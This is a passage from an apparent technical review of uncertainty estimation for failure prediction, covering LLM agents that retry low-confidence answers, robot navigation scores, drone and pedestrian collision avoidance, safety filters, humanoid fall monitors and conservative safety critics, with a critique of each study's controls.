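*Divergent Paths* (2026) used a predictor trained on past runs to stop new runs early once it was fairly sure of the outcome. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of runs early on one tool-use benchmark and 37% on another, and its predictions for those runs were right 84% and 90% of the time, respectively. So early prediction is possible for some agents, as it is for some robots, but usually with a detector trained on past failures.

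### Retrying after completion

Li and colleagues also compared two ways to act on low confidence. In one, the agent pauses whenever its confidence drops below 80%, reflects on what it has done and makes a new plan. In the other, the agent finishes the run, and if its final confidence is below 90%, it is told that its answer was probably wrong and starts again from scratch. It can make up to ten attempts.

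Retrying after completion gave more correct answers for a similar average number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. Accuracy also rose with each additional attempt allowed. The earlier figures suggest why. If the agent accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 90%, it accepts about 47 of 100, and about 32 of those (68%) are correct, compared with 38% of all answers. The agent can then retry the rest.

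The two methods differ in more than timing, however. A restart clears a long record of failed searches from the agent's working text, while an agent that makes a new plan in the middle of a run must work with that record still in place. The restarted agent also has information about which answer to avoid. To isolate the effect of timing, one could add a third method that abandons runs midway and starts afresh.

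### When failed runs agree

Another way to estimate an agent's uncertainty is to run the same task several times and check whether the results agree. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested this with five models, partly on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared one main run per task with three further runs that had more randomness. A separate language model judged whether two runs reached the same outcome, with no information about whether either was correct. They also measured how similar the runs' sequences of actions were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

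| Pair of runs | Pairs with the same outcome | Similarity of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 95% | 0.74 |
| One succeeded, one failed | 22% | 0.58 |
| Both failed | 40% | 0.52 |

Successful runs agreed far more often than failed ones, so agreement is some evidence of success. But two failed runs still reached the same outcome 40% of the time, and an engineer who took agreement as a sign of success would have trusted them. An ensemble has the same weakness when all its members have learned the same mistake.

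Agreement also did not predict whether a retry would help. It was 40% both on tasks that the agent solved in some of its four runs and on tasks that it never solved.

Qwen2.5-7B was the most extreme case, failing all four runs on 31 of the 50 airline tasks. Its sequences of actions were about as similar between two failures (0.49) as between two successes (0.48). Agreement between its runs on the set of actions used had an AUROC of only 0.22 for predicting the outcome, so the runs that agreed most tended to be failures. Bouchard and Chauhan interpret this as evidence that a model can repeat a failing plan, but not that such repetition explains most failures. The AUROC is imprecise because only ten of the 50 main runs succeeded. Two failed runs can also count as having the same outcome without sharing a faulty plan, for example if both hand the customer over to a human.

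The same experiments show that a model's judgement at the end of a run isn't always reliable. Bouchard and Chauhan showed each model its run up to the last action and asked whether the run had succeeded. On a benchmark of tool calls, the probability the model gave to "true" had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85, similar to the results for web research. On the airline tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Scores based on word probabilities in the last turn were close to chance on the customer-service tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B on the airline tasks, the number of turns predicted success better than any of the main uncertainty scores, with an AUROC of 0.70 when shorter runs counted as more likely to succeed.

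### A robot steered by a language model

In *GroundControl*, Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a simulated body. Models that process both images and text steered a robot towards a target object by choosing from eight simple movements, such as stepping forward or turning left. A run succeeded if the robot got within 1 m of the target. Across 300 runs by GPT-4o, their uncertainty score ranked nearly all failures above nearly all successes.

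The score is a weighted sum,

U = 0.30F + 0.25P + 0.20M + 0.15E + 0.10R.

F is high if the distance to the target changes unexpectedly at some step. M is high if the robot often fails to get closer, E if it takes detours, and R if it often reverses its last movement. P measures the lack of progress. If the robot ends no further from the target than it started, P is the final distance divided by the starting distance.

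P nearly determines whether a run succeeded. Among runs with the same starting distance, P alone separates successes from failures perfectly. For example, if a robot starts 5 m from the target, P is at most 0.2 when it ends within 1 m and above 0.2 when it doesn't. Anyone who knows the final distance can also check directly whether the robot ended within 1 m, without estimating uncertainty.

The model's uncertainty about its actions has very little influence on U. It enters only through F, and dropping from complete certainty to 50% confidence at every step could raise U by at most about 0.03. By comparison, if a robot that starts 5 m from the target ends 3 m away instead of 1 m, P alone raises U by 0.10. Darabi and colleagues report no test without the progress terms, so the exact contribution of progress is unknown, but it could account for nearly all of the score's accuracy.

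The paper's comparison with other scores is inconclusive. Its "predictive entropy" score measures how evenly the robot used its eight movements over the whole run, not how certain the model was about each movement, so a confident model on a winding route would get a high value.

Progress can still be a useful warning signal, especially for robots that are stuck but confident. But Darabi and colleagues calculated their score after each run had ended. A robot could calculate a version of it during the run only if it had a measure of its distance to the target. A simulator provides that distance, but a robot looking for a mug in an unfamiliar house may not have it.

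### What carries over to machines

A research agent that submits a wrong answer has usually wasted only time and computing, and it can discard the answer and start again, but a car can't undo a collision. Low confidence at the last step may therefore come early enough for the agent but too late for the car, even if the AUROC is the same for both.

Web research and physical control also differ in when failure becomes unavoidable. A research agent with 40 searches left can usually still find the right answer, however badly it has searched so far. It is hardly ever in an unsafe state until its budget is nearly gone, so low confidence halfway through rarely reflects a failure that is already certain. In the wall example, the crash becomes unavoidable well before the car's last decision. Coding agents fall in between because they can do lasting damage partway through a task, and their halfway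 confidence was also more informative. This gives some reason to expect better early signals in physical tasks than in web research, but three models on one coding benchmark are weak evidence about robots.

The estimates also measure different things. A research agent's final confidence is a judgement on a finished answer, made with all the evidence the agent has collected. Most of the robot scores in earlier sections measure disagreement about the next movement or the novelty of a camera image. An AUROC of 0.85 for the agent's judgement therefore doesn't imply a similar result for the robot scores.

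Retrying also works for robots when a failed attempt does no harm. A robot that misses a cup can open its gripper and try again, but if it knocks the cup off the table, someone has to clean up first. A robot can also make a complete plan and discard it before moving if its confidence is low, much as a software agent discards an answer. This protects it from bad plans, but not from a cup slipping while it carries out a good one.

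## Experiments in which the controller acts on its uncertainty

An uncertainty score that separates failed episodes from successful ones can prevent failures only if it rises early enough and the controller can respond effectively. Researchers test both conditions together by letting the controller slow down, steer away or switch to a backup when its uncertainty is high. If this makes failures rarer without hurting task performance too much, the score is useful in practice, regardless of its AUROC.

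In these experiments, the controller uses its uncertainty estimate at every decision, and a successful intervention changes how the episode ends. The results therefore can't be used to compare the final-step estimates of failures and successes. They do test whether the warning came early enough to avoid failure, which can't be determined from final-step estimates alone.

### Separating the signal from general caution

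A robot that moves slowly has fewer bad collisions, whether it slows down only near danger or everywhere. Suppose a robot crashes in 20 of 100 episodes, and slowing down would prevent half of those crashes. If it slows down in 60 episodes picked at random, these will include about 12 of the 20 that would end in a crash, and crashes will fall from 20 to about 14. If it slows down in the 60 most uncertain episodes, and these include all 20, crashes will fall to 10. Random slowing would therefore have prevented about six of the ten crashes, and using uncertainty to choose the episodes prevented the other four.

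The control condition therefore needs the same amount of caution, applied without the uncertainty estimate. A researcher could lower the speed limit everywhere until the average speed matches that of the uncertainty-aware controller, or trigger the backup at times copied from unrelated episodes. Neither the pedestrian experiments of Flögel and colleagues nor the comparison of SAFE-CHEM with a single policy had such a control. This objection applies less to web research agents that retry low-confidence answers, because replacing randomly chosen answers with new attempts of the same quality wouldn't raise accuracy.

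### Early experiments with drones and pedestrians

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, ran a control of this kind in simulation. They wanted a small drone to learn from its own collisions without breaking, so the collisions had to be slow. An ensemble with dropout received a camera image and a planned movement, and predicted whether the movement would end in a collision. If m is the average of the raw outputs and s their standard deviation, the planner used

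risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + λs)),

where λ sets how much uncertainty counts. The planner multiplied this risk by the square of the speed, so fast flight carried a small penalty only where the risk was low. With m = −2 and no uncertainty, the risk is 12%. With s = 3 and λ = 1 it is 73%, and a drone flying at 0.5 m/s would have to slow to 0.2 m/s to keep the same penalty.

The simulated drone had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 m/s. When it ignored uncertainty, it came close to the target speed but had fast collisions during training. Larger values of λ made the collisions slower, but with the largest value the drone also flew much slower than its target speed.

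As a control, Kahn and colleagues replaced λs with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer but greatly reduced performance. They conclude that the uncertainty estimate responded to the drone's surroundings and did more than slow the drone down everywhere.

However, adding 100 pushes the risk above 99% unless m is below −95, so the planner could probably no longer distinguish a path into the cylinder from a path around it. Capping the drone's speed would have preserved that distinction. Kahn and colleagues also tried a heavier penalty for predicted collisions, which does preserve it, and found no fewer collisions. But if an untrained network wrongly predicts that a path is clear, multiplying a risk near zero by a larger penalty changes little, so this may not have made the drone more cautious. Together,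 the two controls are fair evidence that uncertainty helped in one simulated room with one obstacle.

The tests on real machines had no constant-caution control. A real drone that used uncertainty had far fewer collisions than one that didn't, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach its target of 1.6 m/s. To protect the drone, a human pilot took over when a crash seemed imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. Some of these takeovers might not have been followed by a crash, and a pilot may well take over sooner when a drone is flying fast. The last recorded decision before a takeover also comes earlier than the last decision before an impact, so episodes that end in a takeover would not be comparable to those that end in an impact.

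An experiment with a model car avoided this problem because the car was allowed to crash at full speed, and switches on its front registered each hit. When the car used uncertainty, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s while driving at similar speeds. That result comes from only two training runs for each version.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) extended the method to moving pedestrians. Their simulated robot chose among 11 headings using a weighted sum of the predicted collision risk, the variance of that prediction and the time to the goal. They did not make the robot's speed depend on the variance, because slowing down or stopping can be dangerous, for example on a motorway.

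Lütjens and colleagues labelled the whole history of each episode by how it ended, so if an episode ended in a collision, even its opening steps, when the pedestrian was still far away, were labelled "collision". If 30% of episodes with a certain opening end in a collision, then with enough data all the networks should predict a risk of about 30% at that point, and their disagreement should be low. The predicted risk can then rise as a collision approaches, although nobody marked when the state became unsafe. There is no similar reason for disagreement to rise if the situations along the way are familiar.

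They then disturbed the robot's observations in four ways that it had not encountered in training. The table gives the uncertainty averaged over all steps and compares the robot's collisions with those of a robot trained without the variance term.

| Observations | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Added noise | 0.82 | Fewer |
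| Pedestrian's speed hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| One in five observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Pedestrian's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in all four cases, but a larger rise did not guarantee a larger benefit. Missing observations more than quintupled the uncertainty, but acting on it prevented no more collisions than the baseline did, though the baseline took longer to reach its goal. There was no constant-caution control, so it's also unclear how much of the improvement came from keeping further away from people; a robot that treated every pedestrian as twice as wide might have done equally well.

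In a further test, the robot had trained with pedestrians who made way for it and then met some who didn't, but its uncertainty hardly rose. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty, or that the new pedestrians looked familiar from a distance, because cooperative ones also walk in straight lines when they are far away. In that case the change, like the waxed floor, could not be detected until a pedestrian failed to step aside.

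### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A robot can also plan ahead to avoid uncertainty. The safety filter of Seo and colleagues uses a world model, which predicts how an embedding of the robot's camera images will change after each action. An ensemble estimates the epistemic uncertainty of each prediction, using a calculation similar to the mutual information in the driving experiments. The filter treats any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a conformal threshold as a failure, just as it treats a toppled block.

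The filter then works backwards from both kinds of failure. It classifies a state as unsafe if every course of action leads to a known failure or to an unfamiliar prediction. A backup policy takes over before the robot enters such a state. This definition extends the one used in earlier sections by counting unfamiliar states as failures.

Seo and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car simple enough that they could compute the true unsafe set. The car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can only go straight or turn at 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m. It fails if it strays more than 0.6 m from the centre line. A car on the centre line pointing straight at the edge is already unsafe, because it needs 0.8 m to turn and has only 0.6 m.

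The world model learned from 1,000 drives that never left the permitted strip, so the filter had no examples of failure and had to find the unsafe set from uncertainty alone. The table shows how well it did with different scores.

| Score | Safe states classed as safe | Unsafe states classed as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty of the prediction | 93% | 95% |
| Variance of the ensemble's average predictions | 88% | 97% |
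| Largest noise predicted by any member | 78% | 88% |
| Rarity of the state and action | 98% | 87% |
| Rarity of the state alone | 99% | 56% |

Epistemic uncertainty identified the unsafe set very well here, and the plain variance of the ensemble did almost as well. A score based only on how rare the state is missed 44% of unsafe states. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the world model, which tends to predict familiar states even after unfamiliar actions. In one example, the predicted car drives into a region missing from the data and reappears somewhere safe. A score that ignores the action can't detect the jump, because the new position looks normal.

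Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states recognised from 93% to 85%.

This experiment is close to the best case for the idea that uncertainty is a sign of danger. The data covered safe driving well and contained no failures, so by design the unfamiliar states were also the failed ones.

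A harder simulated task, in which a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one, gives a better idea of the drawbacks. The training data included failures, so all the filters in the table could recognise known failures. Three of the filters also treated uncertain predictions as failures. Each filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

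| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Known failures and ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Two of these filters, one based on epistemic uncertainty and the other on predicted noise, come close to the control condition described above. They overrode almost the same share of actions, but the filter based on epistemic uncertainty had fewer failures and more successes. A similar amount of intervention therefore worked better when epistemic uncertainty guided it, though a better backup policy could explain part of the difference, because each filter learned its own.

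The table also shows that adding epistemic uncertainty to the basic filter prevented ten failures per 100 attempts and left seven more attempts unfinished, while successes rose. Using ensemble variance instead prevented only two more failures but left another 20 attempts unfinished. That might be worthwhile when a failure is dangerous, as with a robot that handles explosives, but hardly when it is harmless, as with one that stacks toy blocks.

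In the Jenga experiment on a real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The filter that used uncertainty prevented more of the collapses than the one that didn't. Because every sequence had originally ended in collapse, the test measures how many failures the filter prevents but not how often it would interrupt harmless moves.

### Risk and uncertainty as separate triggers

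Shithil and Liu also compared several triggers for the same recovery policy while a robot was learning. Their rule starts the policy if either risk or epistemic uncertainty is too high, and they tested it against versions that responded only to risk or only to uncertainty.

The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run, followed by the success rate of the final policy. The tasks were removing the middle block from a stack, putting a nut on a peg and, on a real robot, inserting a USB connector.

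| Trigger for recovery | Blocks | Nut | USB connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 270 events, 67% | 450 events, 52% | 56 events, 71% |
| High risk only | 234 events, 77% | 360 events, 63% | 32 events, 66% |
| High risk or high uncertainty | 154 events, 81% | 310 events, 67% | 15 events, 83% |

Triggering recovery on both uncertainty and risk clearly worked better than using risk alone, but uncertainty was the weaker trigger by itself. Across the three tasks, the combined rule had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. These percentages imply a total of about 695 events for uncertainty alone, compared with 626 for risk alone, 479 for the combined rule and 776 without recovery. Uncertainty alone prevented only about a tenth of the unsafe events, possibly because it stayed low in the kinds of failure that the critic's training data covered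 best.

General caution could account for some of the improvement, because a rule with two triggers intervenes at least as often as a rule with either trigger alone at the same thresholds. A fairer test would have lowered the risk-only rule's threshold until both rules intervened equally often. Still, general caution rarely makes a robot more successful at its task, and here success on the USB task rose from 66% to 83%. After 175 minutes of one training run, the combined rule also completed insertions in 7.6 seconds, while a similar method with a risk-only critic took 11.4 seconds.

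The counts cover all of training, so they combine two effects of recovery. Recovery can prevent a violation directly, but it also changes the data the robot learns from, and a robot that learns faster proposes fewer dangerous actions later. The USB counts are also small, with three training runs of three hours for each method.

### Known to be unrecoverable, or not yet understood

Low uncertainty can mean that a state is safe or that the robot is certain to fail. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into their data collection in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*. They trained a monitor for the Unitree G1, a walking robot with 29 joints, to predict whether a particular balancing controller could bring the robot back to a standstill within three seconds. A state counts as unrecoverable if that controller could not do so, even though a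 better one might still save the robot.

The monitor needs examples from the edge of what the balancing controller can handle, and ordinary walking rarely produces them. Placing the simulated robot directly in random poses doesn't work, because its feet may end up inside the floor, which makes the simulator produce nonsense. Feng and colleagues therefore trained an explorer that nudges the robot's hips and pushes its torso to reach new states.

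| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low predicted failure** | Known to be recoverable | Not yet understood, so the explorer seeks it |
| **High predicted failure** | Known to be unrecoverable, so the explorer avoids it | Not yet understood, so the explorer seeks it |

The balancing controller tries to recover from each new state, and the result becomes training data. A state that looked dangerous only because it was unfamiliar can then be reclassified as recoverable. Over 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states that the monitor recognised after hard pushes rose from 67% to 89%, and in the hardest group it rose from 43% to 87%. Exploration thus removes some of the false alarms caused by treating every unfamiliar state as unsafe.

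Once the robot is in use, the monitor switches it from walking to balancing if predicted failure or uncertainty is too high. Feng and colleagues simulated 4,096 trials for each setting, with a normal walking policy and with one whose sensors were noisy and sometimes cut out.

| Walking policy and push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
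| Normal, pushes of up to 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded, no push | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded, pushes of up to 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The largest reductions in falls are the least informative about the signal, because they came with the degraded policy. The monitor switched in over 93% of those trials, so a rule that always switched to balancing might have prevented nearly as many falls. The normal policy is a better test, because the monitor never switched during undisturbed walking. With that policy, the monitor prevented about a quarter of the falls under the strongest pushes, although Feng and colleagues report that it predicted every fall in advance. As in the wall example, a warning can come before the impact and still be too late. Under these pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after the monitor first predicted a fall with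 high confidence.

Feng and colleagues also tried a monitor trained with a simpler method, which triggered in more than 86% of harmless states. The normal policy still fell more often with this monitor than with their own, so more switching didn't mean fewer falls. This comparison partly controls for general caution, but it doesn't isolate the value of uncertainty, because both monitors also predict failure and the published switching rates don't separate switches triggered by uncertainty from those triggered by predicted failure.

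### When caution stops the robot from working

Too much caution can stop a controller from finishing its task, as with the stalled robots in *When World Models Lie* and the unfinished block tasks. It can also stop a controller from learning. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in safety critics that predict the future cost of an action. Touching a hazard, for example, adds to the cost.

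A conservative safety critic is designed to overestimate costs so that the controller doesn't treat untested actions as safe. But if it overestimates them everywhere, its predictions for different actions can become almost the same. Suppose three directions have true costs of 0, 2 and 10, and the critic predicts 9, 9.5 and 10. The first direction is safe, but its predicted cost is so close to the others that training does little to steer the controller that way. In a simulated course with 20 hazards, the conservative critic's errors in how cost changes from place to place were more than three times as large as those of an ordinary critic.

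Bethell and colleagues propose to overestimate costs mainly where the critic is uncertain. They give each training example an uncertainty score u, which is high if learning from the example would change the critic's weights in ways that the other examples don't determine. The pressure to overestimate is then proportional to

log(1 + u),

and doubles if the predicted cost is above average. An example with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1, while one with u = 10 and an above-average cost gets 4.8. Familiar safe areas therefore keep nearly accurate costs, and unfamiliar areas that look costly get the strongest warning. With this critic, the error in how cost changes fell to about a sixth of the ordinary critic's.

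Bethell and colleagues also give the most uncertain examples an artificial cost, averaged from similar examples that the critic predicts confidently, with closer ones counting for more. If the nearest neighbour has a cost of 0 and another, four times as far away, has a cost of 10, the artificial cost is 2. This stops the critic from avoiding unexplored areas forever, but it lowers uncertainty without any new observation. If the example lies just inside a hazard and its nearest neighbour lies just outside, the critic learns too low a cost. They limit how far each of these updates can move the critic's predictions, which reduces the effect of a wrong cost but doesn't correct it.

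The table shows the average reward and cost in ten runs after training, on three simulated driving tasks that each allowed a cost of 5.

| Critic | 20 hazards | Buttons, fewer hazards | Buttons, more hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reward 9.1, cost 41.8 | Reward 5.4, cost 71.4 | Reward 9.1, cost 31.3 |
| Ordinary | Reward 11.5, cost 31.2 | Reward 2.6, cost 0 | Reward 0.1, cost 0 |
| Conservative | Reward 9.4, cost 27.0 | Reward 4.0, cost 7.9 | Reward 6.3, cost 14.1 |
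| Uncertainty-weighted | Reward 9.5, cost 20.2 | Reward 6.4, cost 15.9 | Reward 8.5, cost 13.6 |

On the last task, the car with the ordinary critic had no violations but earned almost no reward. A study that counted only violations would have ranked it first. The car with the uncertainty-weighted critic earned far more, but its average cost was well above the limit on all three tasks, and on the easier button task it was twice that of the car with the conservative critic. Costs also varied enormously between runs, so ten runs are too few to show which critic is safer. The 40% reduction in violations that Bethell and colleagues highlight was measured during training on the easier button task, relative to a car with no safety critic.
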